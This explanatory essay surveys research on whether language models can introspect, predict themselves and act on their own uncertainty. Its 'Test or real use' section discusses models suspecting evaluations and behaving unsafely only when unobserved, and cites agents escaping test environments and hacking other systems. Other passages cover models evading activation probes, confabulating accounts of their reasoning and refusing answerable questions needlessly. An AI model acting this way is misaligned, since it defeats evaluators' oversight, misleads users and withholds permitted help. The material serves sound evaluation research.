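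Researchers could test Variengien's explanation by giving two copies of a model the same text and then training them to different levels of skill. If the copies still described their abilities in the same way, the text would be the more likely source of their self-models. Models might still be able to learn from their own past performance. Kadavath and colleagues' models learned to predict their own accuracy, but only after researchers had scored their answers and trained them on the results.

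## What language models can report about their inner states and circumstances

If models learn about themselves mainly from text about earlier systems, a model's explanation of how it reached an answer may only repeat what people write about such answers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced the computation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. As Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues recount in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), the network used several mechanisms at once, including one that responds to sums near 92. The model answered correctly, but when the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described steps it had not taken. Its description of another calculation, which involved a square root, matched what the network had done.

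A model can also infer things about itself from its own output. Comsa and Shanahan found that a model could correctly report its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words. But when Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature regardless of the actual setting, and after a "factual" sentence it generally reported a low one. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) adds that a different model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text.

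People explain their own behaviour unreliably too. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some scholars regard human introspection as an elaborate illusion. Language models are easier to study in this respect because researchers can read and change a model's internal states, then check whether its reports change too.

### What a report has to show

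*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for a report to count as introspective. Suppose the driverless car displays the message "front camera dirty".

- The message must be accurate.
- The dirt must cause the message, so that wiping the lens would make it disappear. A car that shows the message every morning fails this condition, even on mornings when the lens is dirty.
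- The cause must act inside the car. If the car infers a dirty lens from its own late braking, it is using evidence that a passenger also has.
- The car must represent the fact about its camera before it reports it. In a language model, this excludes cases where a state simply leaks out as a word. If researchers push a network towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about, it may write "I am thinking about love" only because "love" has become the likeliest next word.

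Lindsey's experiments give only indirect evidence on the last condition, which *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) describes as the hardest to meet. Everything a language model writes depends on its hidden states. A model that labels a film review as positive uses its own representation of the review, yet nobody calls that introspection. Singh and colleagues make the same point about reports of tampering, arguing that a simple rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large could be accurate without representing them as the system's own states. The same dispute between first-order and second-order accounts arose over monkeys that declined memory tests.

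Introspection in a weaker sense would already help a system that has to decide how far to trust its answer, so such a system does not need the strongest version of introspection. In this weaker sense, an internal state causes the system's report about it, and the system does not infer the state from outside evidence.

### Injecting a concept

Lindsey's main test, which he devised in 2025, plants a known state in the network and asks about it. He records the network's activations (its hidden states) as the model prepares to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average activations for other words. The difference is a vector that roughly represents bread. In a separate conversation, he adds it at one layer of the network:

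New activations = old activations + strength × concept vector

In the prompt, researchers tell the model that they can inject thoughts and ask whether it detects one. A trial succeeds only if the reply is coherent, identifies the injected concept, and reports the injection before mentioning that concept. Without the last requirement, a model could notice that it kept writing about bread, for example, and infer that the concept had been injected.

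Claude Opus 4.1, a model from August 2025, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and injection strength. It never reported an injection in 100 trials without one, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, so guessing can't explain the successes. But it is a weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.2 + 0.8 × ½ = 0.60 if each success counts as a "yes", the same as for the driverless car's log.

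To test whether injections simply made the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. The model might also have claimed a detection just to bring up the injected concept, but it still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials when he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. The explanation in the prompt mattered more, since only 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection when he just asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual.

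In one failed trial, the model denied detecting an injection of "ocean" and added that the ocean remained calm. Stronger injections often made the model talk about the concept without reporting that anything had happened to it. Even in successful trials, the experiment supports only the model's claims about whether a concept was injected and which one. It cannot confirm the model's added claim that the thought felt "overly intense".

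In a more natural task, Lindsey asked the model for the first word that came to mind, then replaced its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". The model usually said afterwards that it hadn't meant to say that word. When he injected "bread" into the activations from before the reply, the model more often accepted the word as its own and invented a reason for it. Injecting an unrelated concept, or injecting "bread" after the reply, didn't have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on a record of what it had been about to say. That satisfies the condition about causes, although the injection made the judgement false.

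### What the model detects

A detector that says only "something is wrong" is less useful than one that identifies the fault. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Both detected injections far more often than they identified the concept:

| Model | Detected, best layer | Named correctly, best layer | False alarms |
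|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |

Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses about the injected concept, 74.8% were "apple". If the model had a blurred view of the concept, its wrong guesses would probably be related words, such as "cake" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect an anomaly but not its content, which they then make up. In another of their tests, mentioning the concept's name earlier in the conversation helped the models name the concept much more than it helped them detect the injection, which suggests that naming and detection depend on different mechanisms.

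Their controls also weaken the detection result. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection into another model as into itself. At one of the better layers, where this problem was small, an injection still led Qwen to say in 29% of coherent replies that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes 16.3% of the time when they asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Reports about its own state were still more frequent than any of these, so some of the effect remains.

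*Latent Introspection* (2026) gives evidence that some information about an injected concept reaches the model's report. Models had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Their choices carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the correct concept, compared with 3.17 bits for perfect choices among nine equally common concepts. Lederman and Mahowald object that an injection makes the concept's name more likely to appear whether or not the model recognizes the concept, and the design does not clearly separate this effect from recognition.

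Singh and colleagues asked whether models detect tampering or just an unusual state. They added trials in which they used the prompt to push a model towards a concept, without directly altering its activations. Four open-weight models frequently reported these as injections, even when instructed to tell the two apart. *Latent Introspection* argues that a prompt also changes hidden states, so the models may have access to the state and be wrong only about its source. A driverless car would need to make this distinction, because it should be cautious about the road if a camera image is unusual but distrust all its visual data if its image processor is damaged.

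*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) searched the open-weight model Gemma3-27B for the source of the detections. It found one set of features, or patterns of activity, that pushes the model towards answering "no" by default, and another set that responds to many kinds of disturbance and suppresses the first. A general inclination to say yes cannot fully explain the detections. For 23.3% of the tested pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected both the difference between the two concepts' vectors and the exact opposite of that difference, which a single "yes" direction could not produce.

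The ability depends on training done after the initial stage of text prediction. Before this training, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. The training eliminated the false alarms but also taught the model to deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in the activations that produces refusals, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%, which raised the AUROC from about 0.55 to 0.78. A model can therefore deny detecting anything out of a habit learned in training, even when the information is present.

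### The default "can't answer" circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the 2025 Anthropic study that traced the addition of 36 and 59, had found a similar mechanism. It concerns whether the model knows the answer to a question, which is more useful to detect than an injected thought. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features that lead the model to decline are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model therefore answers when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. If the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the default features stay active and the model says that it doesn't know.

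The researchers confirmed the mechanism by intervening. When they artificially activated the features for a familiar name, the model answered that Batkin plays chess.

The same failure can happen without intervention because a name can be familiar even when the requested fact is not. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous image recognition paper that he did not write. His name had apparently suppressed the model's default of declining to answer, even though the model could not recall any of his papers.

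Lindsey points out that the mechanism for recognising a name seems to operate separately from the one that retrieves facts about it. If so, the model's decision to answer is a prediction based on the name's familiarity, not a report on whether retrieval has worked. A student who recognises a chapter title may likewise expect to remember the chapter. Familiarity is a useful cue when the name is completely unknown, and least reliable when the model has heard of the subject but doesn't know the detail. A car could make a similar mistake during a power cut at a well-known junction if recognising the place switched off its caution.

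### Predicting one's own behaviour

Another way to test for private self-knowledge is to compare a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models about replies they had not yet given. For instance, a model received the start of a sentence and had to state the second character of the text it would write next. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer was "u". The model had to answer without first writing out the reply or any reasoning.

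Untrained models did no better than always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They also trained a second model on the same amount of data about the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of task.

| Model whose behaviour is to be predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
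|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

General ability can't explain the difference, because each model predicted itself better than the other model did. A shortage of examples can't explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples. Kadavath and colleagues had found a much smaller advantage of this kind when models predicted their own accuracy.

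In a further experiment, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of self-prediction. Where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If it had relied on a stored description of its earlier self, its predictions would have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

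The most likely explanation is that the model partly computes its reply and then uses that to report the property in question. This would also explain where the method fails. No model could predict the length of its reply or the sentiment of a film review it would write, since it can't compute a whole review before producing its first word. Llama also had no advantage in predicting whether it would abandon its answer when someone asked "Are you sure?". It predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

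*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers a different explanation for such results. Two models trained on different data process a sentence differently, so each may predict itself better simply because it resembles itself. In related work that Lindsey describes, models predicted similar models well and had no further advantage in predicting themselves. Lindsey calls the ability to predict oneself self-modelling and reserves "introspection" for access to current states. Either way, self-prediction has limited practical value, because anyone who wants to know how a model will answer a short question can ask it, and the method fails on long tasks, where predictions would help most.

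An experiment by Plunkett and colleagues provides better evidence of useful self-knowledge. They trained GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its choices. But training may have stored the weights as facts about the model, which it then recalled instead of observing its decisions.

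### Neurofeedback

In neurofeedback, a person watches a display driven by their own brain activity and learns to change that activity. Ji-An and colleagues adapted the method to language models. They prompted a model with sentences about moral and immoral acts, each labelled 0 or 1 according to the model's own activations along one chosen direction. The model then had to label a new sentence, or shift its activations towards the pattern associated with one of the labels.

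Labelling improved with more examples. It worked best for the direction that separated moral from immoral sentences and less well for directions without a clear meaning. It fell short of what an ideal observer could have achieved with the same activations, so the models could report only a small part of what the network represents. A model could shift its activations considerably when it wrote its own sentence, but much less when the researchers supplied the sentence.

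But a model can learn to label moral sentences without reading its own activations, because the moral content is in the text. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input words alone, before the network had processed them in context. For the directions without an obvious meaning, these classifiers matched or beat the language models. Singh and colleagues also constructed an arbitrary direction from shuffled labels, so that the model could not use the sentences' meaning. Its accuracy then fell almost to what it would get by always choosing the more common label.

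*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) used a less obvious target. Its models read a false claim, such as that the capital of France is Rome, and had to report how strongly it competed with what they had learned in training. Here too, Singh and colleagues could predict the labels from the input. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" reached 57% accuracy on one of Gemma's two measures, compared with 48% for Gemma itself. One stronger result from the original study is that injecting a state that represented the false claim changed the models' reports, although the text stayed the same. This shows that the state affects the report, but the state would also affect the answer of a model that was merely answering a question about France.

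Aoki and colleagues removed the clues in the text. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns and received a score after each turn. The score depended on how positive the sentence looked in the model's activations, but the prompt did not reveal this. Positive activations earned a high score in some sessions, negative ones did in others, and the score was random in the rest. On neutral sentences, the activations grew more positive in all three cases, so most of the change was unrelated to the feedback. Across four models and three sets of sentences, any effects of the feedback were small and inconsistent.

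That result counts against control of activations by trial and error, which is harder than following an instruction. Lindsey told Claude models to think about aquariums while copying an unrelated sentence, and the concept became more active than when he told them not to think about aquariums. In Opus 4.1, the concept faded before the last layer and so left no trace in the text. But the word "aquariums" was in the prompt, so the model did not need to discover anything about itself. Both results matter to engineers who monitor models with probes, because a model that could control its activations at will could hide its errors from a probe. So far, the evidence for such control is weak when the model doesn't know what the probe measures.

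### Games that reward self-knowledge

All these tests ask a model to describe or manipulate its states. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) instead used games in which, as in the experiments with monkeys, self-knowledge helps the model, which never has to report it.

In the Delegate Game, a model answers each question itself or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen, and it should pass the questions it would get wrong. Ackerman compared these decisions with the model's results on the same questions in a separate test, controlling for visible signs of difficulty such as topic, length and how many educated people would know the answer. The correlation between being right and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions, which corresponds to about 9% of the remaining variation. When he replaced correctness with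 the spread of the model's answer probabilities, the correlation reached nearly 0.5 in the best model. Some models therefore acted on their own uncertainty, but that uncertainty was a mediocre predictor of their errors.

They also acted on misleading cues. Several models delegated questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at answering them. OpenAI's models tended not to delegate, even to a stronger teammate. A team that divides questions well should beat both of its members, but only Claude Sonnet 3.5's team did, by 5.4 and 8.6 percentage points on two of the sets.

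The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test but not the answer it gave. The prompt says that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one. To succeed, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason, so Ackerman measured how often they did so when the prompt said only that the answer had got lost:

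Score = (change rate in the game − change rate when "lost") / (1 − change rate when "lost")

If a model changes 20% of its answers in the neutral version and 50% in the game, its score is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. A model could score high without self-knowledge. With four options, a model that picked at random in the game would change 75% of its answers and score 0.69. Ackerman therefore checked whether models were guessing at random, choosing implausible options or becoming more erratic. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini showed an effect on both sets of multiple-choice questions that none of these strategies could explain. Even the best models changed their answers at most half as often as they should have.

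Of the four designs, the games are the most relevant to safe action because they measure whether a signal changes a decision. They tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newer ones did better.

### Identity, date and tools

A model can report its circumstances more easily than its inner states in one respect, because much of the information comes from outside the model. The system prompt can give the model its name, today's date and a list of its tools. Repeating these facts does not require introspection, but the model still needs them. An agent that assumes no time has passed since its training data ended will misjudge which facts are out of date, and one that wrongly believes it has web access may invent a search result.

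The main early test was the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues introduced in 2024. According to Chen and colleagues, it has seven categories of task and more than 13,000 questions, which test whether a model knows facts about itself, recognises its own writing, predicts its own behaviour and can tell a test from real use. Lindsey reports that some models predicted their own outputs fairly well, but all of them were barely above chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would apply. When Binder and colleagues trained models to predict their own behaviour, performance improved on one closely related task in the dataset, but the training had no consistent effect on the rest. Knowledge of one's circumstances therefore seems to be a collection of separate skills. Similarly, models in Variengien's tests could name their family but not their version.

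### Test or real use

By 2026, models had become much more likely to suspect that they were being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic found that the model voiced such suspicions more often than other recent Claude models did. According to a November 2026 report by Help Net Security, the company said this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

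The 96% figure is evidence that the model can tell tests from real use only if the model raises the possibility of a test less often in real use. If it does so in 10% of real tasks, its suspicion has an AUROC of 0.93. If it does so in 96% of them, the AUROC is 0.5, which is no better than chance.

If a model behaves differently when it suspects it is being tested, tests are weaker evidence of how it behaves otherwise. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 tests, a model suspects it is being tested in 960 and does nothing unsafe in those, but it acts unsafely in 4 of the other 40.

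Unsafe rate in the tests = 4 / 1,000 = 0.4%

If the model suspects a test in only 10% of real tasks, and otherwise behaves as it did in the 40 unsuspecting runs, then:

Unsafe rate in real use = 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 0% = 9%

The same weakness applies when none of the 1,000 runs is unsafe. Evaluators could normally be 95% confident that the true rate of unsafe runs is below 0.3%, but if only the 40 runs in which the model did not suspect a test are informative about real use, that limit rises to about 7%.

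Discarding the runs in which a model says it suspects a test may bias an evaluation. Scenarios that strongly tempt a model to misbehave also tend to look artificial, so the remaining runs may be the ones with the least temptation. A model's written suspicion is also an unreliable record of what the network represents. The model may mention a test out of habit without acting differently, or represent the situation as a test without mentioning it. Evaluators could adapt Lindsey's method by strengthening or weakening the activation pattern for "this is a test" while leaving the scenario unchanged. A change in behaviour would suggest that the test result depended on the suspicion, although the intervention might also disturb other parts of the network.

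The opposite mistake, taking a real system for a test, can do direct harm. A driverless car that wrongly classified its surroundings as a test track might treat a real cyclist as a dummy. A software agent might similarly treat a live server as part of an exercise. A model that more readily classifies situations as tests will make this mistake more often, unless it is also good at recognising real use.

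Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems. An agent could do this because it mistook the other systems for part of the test, or while correctly representing them as real. Clearer boundaries and labels would help only in the first case. Asking the agent afterwards would not settle which case applied, because it could read its own log and compose a plausible explanation, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did when explaining its sum.

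## Deciding whether to act, find out more, ask or stop

A self-driving car at a broken traffic signal can drive on, collect more sensor data, ask a remote operator or stop. Estimating its own uncertainty makes the car safer only if the estimate affects that choice. Even when the estimate is accurate, the choice also depends on the consequences of a mistake, a delay or a question to the operator.

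### The threshold for acting

Suppose a right manoeuvre is worth 1, a wrong one costs 9 and stopping is worth 0. If the car is right with probability p:

Expected value of acting = p − 9 × (1 − p) = 10p − 9

The expected value of acting, 10p − 9, is positive only when p is above 0.9, so the car should act if it is more than 90% sure and stop otherwise. If the car can also ask a remote operator who always knows the right manoeuvre, and asking subtracts 0.2 from the payoff, then asking is worth 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 at any level of confidence. Acting is better than asking only if 10p − 9 is more than 0.8, which raises the threshold for acting to 98%.

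C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, published the general form of this calculation in 1957. Under Chow's reject rule, a machine should decline to classify a character if the probability of its best guess is below:

(cost of an error − cost of declining) / (cost of an error − cost of being right)

A benefit counts as a negative loss. Stopping has a loss of 0, so the car's threshold is (9 − 0) / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Asking the operator has a loss of −0.8, so the threshold is (9 + 0.8) / (9 + 1) = 0.98.

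The rule gives the best decisions only if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose the car is 95% sure at a kind of junction where it is right only 73% of the time. Without an operator, it calculates an average gain of 9.5 − 9 = 0.5 per junction, but the actual average is 7.3 − 9 = −1.7. Barkan's software contractors failed in much the same way, by making reasonable decisions from inflated estimates. If an operator is available, the car's overconfidence does no harm, because 95% is below the 98% threshold and the car asks the operator.

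Correcting the car's confidence from 95% to 73% would end the losses, but the car would then stop at every such junction and gain nothing. To do better, it has to be more confident at the junctions it handles well than at the others. If it is right 96% of the time at half of the junctions and 50% at the rest, it still averages 73%. By acting only at the first half, it would gain an average of 0.6 at each of those, or 0.3 across all the junctions.

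### What another look is worth

The value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do by deciding after learning something than by deciding now. For the operator's answer, this is 1 minus the expected value of deciding now.

| Car's confidence | Value of deciding now | Value of the operator's answer | Ask at a cost of 0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Yes |
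| 0.98 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Makes no difference |
| 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No |

A second camera is less reliable than the operator. Suppose it agrees with the car's reading 90% of the time when the reading is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong. A car that is 85% sure would stop without a second look. With one, it can drive on if the camera agrees and stop if it doesn't:

Value of the look = 0.85 × 0.9 − 9 × 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.36

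The look is worth taking if the harm from the delay is less than 0.36. Information is valuable only if it could change the decision, so a car that is already 99% sure gains nothing from looking. Even if the second camera disagreed, the car would still be 93% sure and would drive on. The look is also worthless if both cameras make the same mistakes. If the second camera agreed with 90% of wrong readings too, its agreement would leave the car's confidence at 85%.

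### Robots that ask for help

Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called KnowNo that makes the robot ask which one. A language model proposes four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the software adds E, "an option not listed here". The model gives each letter a probability, and conformal prediction keeps every option whose probability is above a cut-off set on earlier examples. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it shows them to a person, who picks one or halts the robot.

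This extends the guarantee from sets to plans. If the person always answers correctly, the robot chooses a wrong step only when the right one is missing from the set, and the user decides how often that may happen. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues scored each example by the lowest probability the model gave to any right step, so that the cut-off covers the whole task. They calibrated the method on 400 examples, which took about an hour and a half to label for single-step tasks and four hours for longer ones.

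The main baseline, Simple Set, adds options in order of probability until their total probability passes a chosen level. Ren and colleagues tuned it to match KnowNo's planning success in simulation, then ran both methods on real robots and compared how often each needed help. A robot arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, which the model only partly knew, and a mobile robot handled objects in an office kitchen.

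| Method | Sorting: tasks completed | Sorting: steps with help | Kitchen: tasks completed | Kitchen: tasks with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 74% | 58% | 76% | 67% |
| Simple Set | 72% | 72% | 75% | 81% |
| Never asks | 38% | 0% | 51% | 0% |

Asking for help nearly doubled the robot's success at sorting, but it needed help at least once in 92% of KnowNo's trials. Much of the ambiguity in the instructions was deliberate, so a household robot with clearer instructions might ask less. In the kitchen, where the target was 85%, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of the tasks, because the guarantee doesn't cover dropped objects. The guarantee also assumes that the robot has correctly identified what is on the counter.

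The guarantee still holds with a weaker model, but the robot asks for help more often. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content, planning success stayed at 87% and the share of tasks that needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

Unlike the threshold rule, KnowNo limits how often the robot is wrong without considering how bad each mistake would be. It applies the same target error rate to putting a block on the wrong side of a bowl and putting metal in a microwave. A user can set a stricter target for dangerous tasks, but the robot will then ask more questions about them. Later work by some of the same researchers used conformal prediction to decide when a robot has found out enough. The robot explores a building to answer a question about it and stops once only one answer remains in the set.

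### Fast and slow solvers

A program can also get help from a slower program. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, propose an architecture called SOFAI (Slow and Fast AI), in which a fast solver answers every problem first and reports its confidence. A metacognitive module accepts the answer at once if the confidence is high enough for what is at stake, or if too little time or memory remains to do anything else. Otherwise it makes a more careful comparison, and runs the slow solver only if:

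Expected reward of the slow answer − expected reward of the fast answer > cost of the slow solver

The module applies the value-of-information calculation to computation instead of a question. Suppose the fast answer would earn 10 if it were right. The module multiplies this by the fast solver's confidence, so at 0.6 the expected reward is 6. If the slow solver's expected reward is 9 and the penalty for running it is 2, the gain of 3 exceeds the penalty and the module runs it. At a confidence of 0.8, the gain is only 1, so the module keeps the fast answer.

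The module estimates the rewards from a record of each solver's past performance. Bergamaschi Ganapini and colleagues assume that the module has enough experience of exactly the same problem, but a system in unfamiliar conditions lacks that experience. *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation* (2022) found that, in the familiar setting of a simulated grid, the two solvers together reached good decisions faster than either alone.

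*Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models* (Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the design to language models. In SOFAI-LM, the fast solver is a small language model that gets up to 15 attempts, with feedback after each failure. If it still fails, the module calls a reasoning model of about the same size. The two test tasks were colouring the 25 points of a graph so that no two connected points shared a colour, and repairing faulty code.

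| Task | SOFAI-LM | Reasoning model alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 42% | 2% |
| Python repair | 70% | 37% |
| C++ repair | 73% | 40% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on average. However, its metacognitive module could check each answer directly. In graph colouring it counted the connected points that shared a colour, and in code repair it ran each program through hidden tests. The reasoning model on its own got no such feedback. The experiment therefore shows how much good control can achieve when monitoring is nearly perfect. It isn't evidence that either model could detect its own errors without such checks, which a driverless car doesn't have before it enters a junction.

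Khandelwal and colleagues also varied the information the module passed to the reasoning model. Including the failed attempts improved results in code repair but worsened them in graph colouring. The researchers suggest that a failed program is mostly correct and needs a local repair, whereas a wrong colouring may need a fresh start. A system that detects its own failure may therefore still have to decide whether to build on the failed attempt or discard it.

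### Agents that switch strategy

An agent in an unfamiliar environment may have nobody to ask and no slower solver to call. In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built agents that estimate their competence at a task and use the estimate to choose another approach.

Valiente and Pilly's first version controls a simulated robot arm. It extends Dreamer-v3, a system that learns a model of its environment and uses it to predict the results of its actions. They added a predictor whose five outputs estimate whether the agent will succeed and, if so, in which fifth of the available time. Five ones mean success in the first fifth, and five zeros mean failure. At each step, the agent adjusts its internal state in the direction that raises the predicted chance of success, then takes the action it would normally take in that adjusted state. This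 can move it away from a habitual action that is likely to fail, according to the predictor.

The second version uses a language model to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation. Valiente and Pilly compared the first version with ordinary Dreamer-v3 and the second with language-model agents that relied on prompts alone. In both comparisons, the MUSE agents were better at solving tasks unlike those they had trained on.

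The competence predictor can be wrong about a new task because it learned from earlier ones. An agent that searches for strategies that raise the prediction may then find one that only looks promising. MUSE reduces this risk by continuing to learn, so that a failed attempt lowers the estimate for the next one. This works well in a simulator, where an agent can drop a cup many times without doing damage. If the penalty for a wrong action is nine times the reward for a right one, an agent can't discover many of its limits this way without losing too much.

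### Finding an error without being able to fix it

Shakarian, Simari and Bastian (2025) explain in *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* why detecting errors is often easier than correcting them. A well-trained classifier has already chosen the most likely label, so without new information any other choice is worse. Suppose a car's software labels 100 vehicles as vans, but only 30 are vans, while 25 are lorries, 25 are buses and 20 are ambulances. A monitor that flags all 100 labels as doubtful catches 70 errors. But if the software then changes every label to "lorry", one of the two most common alternatives, it will have 25 right labels instead of 30.

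They prove a narrower theorem about precision, the share of a label's uses that are correct. If the vehicles relabelled as "lorry" are actually lorries less often than those the software had already labelled "lorry", adding them cannot raise the label's precision. For example, if 80 of 100 existing labels are correct, adding 100 more, of which 25 are correct, lowers precision from 80% to about 53%.

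This theorem alone doesn't imply a limit on overall accuracy, although Shakarian presents it as one in his 2026 review. If 60 of the flagged vehicles were lorries, relabelling all the flagged vehicles as lorries would lower the precision of "lorry" from 80% to 70% but double the number of correct labels from 30 to 60. The limit on accuracy comes from the explanation about the most likely label.

A system can correct errors well even when it detects them poorly. *Error Detection and Correction for Interpretable Mathematics in Large Language Models* (Yang, Cornelio and colleagues, 2025) describes EDCIM, in which Phi-3, a small language model, turns algebra problems into equations. EDCIM flags equations that are unusually complex, have no solution or vary too much across ten attempts, and sends them to GPT-4o, a much stronger model, with a note on what looks wrong. It reached 87.7% accuracy,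 although only 48.8% of its flags were correct.

On its own, Phi-3 was right on 75.2% of the problems. EDCIM flagged 38.3% of its answers. In a related run with stricter flagging, GPT-4o repaired 75.7% of the wrong answers it received and kept 92.5% of the right ones. Applying those rates to 1,000 problems shows where the gain comes from:

| Flagged answers | Before correction | Right after correction |
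|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first | 187 | 142 |
| Right at first | 196 | 181 |

The correction gains 142 right answers and loses 15, which raises Phi-3's total from 752 to 879, or 87.9%, very close to the reported figure. More than half of the warnings were false, but they did little harm because GPT-4o seldom changed a right answer to a wrong one. A detector with a higher precision of 76.1% missed more errors and led to a lower final accuracy of 86.0%.

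Both results can hold because relabelling a van as a lorry uses no new evidence, whereas GPT-4o reads the problem again and has abilities that Phi-3 lacks. When Phi-3 had to correct its own flagged answers, accuracy rose only to 78.8%, the same as a majority vote over its ten attempts. GPT-4o alone scored 91.6%, so EDCIM's detector mainly saved money by sending only about two fifths of the work to the stronger model. Even a perfect detector would have raised accuracy only to 93.4%.

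### Doubt that doesn't reach the answer

KnowNo, SOFAI and EDCIM all use a separate program to act on the measure of doubt. If more than one option remains in KnowNo's set, the robot asks for help, regardless of what the language model would have chosen. An ordinary chatbot has no such program, so nothing requires its answer to agree with its reasoning. It may write that a question lacks a necessary fact and then answer it anyway.

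The reasoning models in *AbstentionBench* often did this, but they abstained more when a prompt listed the situations in which they should abstain. The list added no facts about any particular question, so the models must already have been able to recognise many of the unanswerable ones. Cacioli's trivia experiment provides similar evidence, since the models' own confidence scores were enough to filter out many of their errors.

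The gap between monitoring and behaviour also appears in agents. In the baseline test of *Agentic Self-Awareness*, the agent usually recognised that a task was blocked, but in about half of those cases it either did not act on that judgement or did not defend it when challenged.

Improving how a model responds to doubt can't prevent errors it makes with high confidence. Liu and colleagues list overconfidence, repetition of the same flaw, and a mismatch between reasoning and answer as patterns in hallucination. They also cite work by Simhi and colleagues, who found that models across several families hallucinate with high certainty. A rule that withholds uncertain answers will let those errors through. Before changing how a model responds to doubt, developers can check whether its confidence scores help identify errors by applying a simple cut-off to past scores and counting the errors this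 would have prevented.

### Needless refusal

A system can also stop too readily. OpenAI's Astra may be an example, since it declined most of the questions in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* even when the right option was present.

Whether a refusal is needless depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, as well as on whether the answer would have been right. Suppose a car is right 97% of the time at a junction but only 85% sure. It stops because it is below the 90% threshold, and gives up an expected gain of 10 × 0.97 − 9 = 0.7. The overconfident car in the earlier example lost 1.7 by driving on, more than twice as much. A chatbot recommending a film might lose only 0.5 for a wrong answer, so its threshold would be 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33%. If it stayed silent below 90%, it would withhold a lot of useful advice.

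The comparison between the two cars assumes that stopping has no drawbacks, which may be true in a parking space but isn't in a traffic lane.

### San Francisco, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco while Waymo's driverless taxis were carrying passengers. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of the cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. According to a photo caption in the article, one car couldn't detect the traffic lights.

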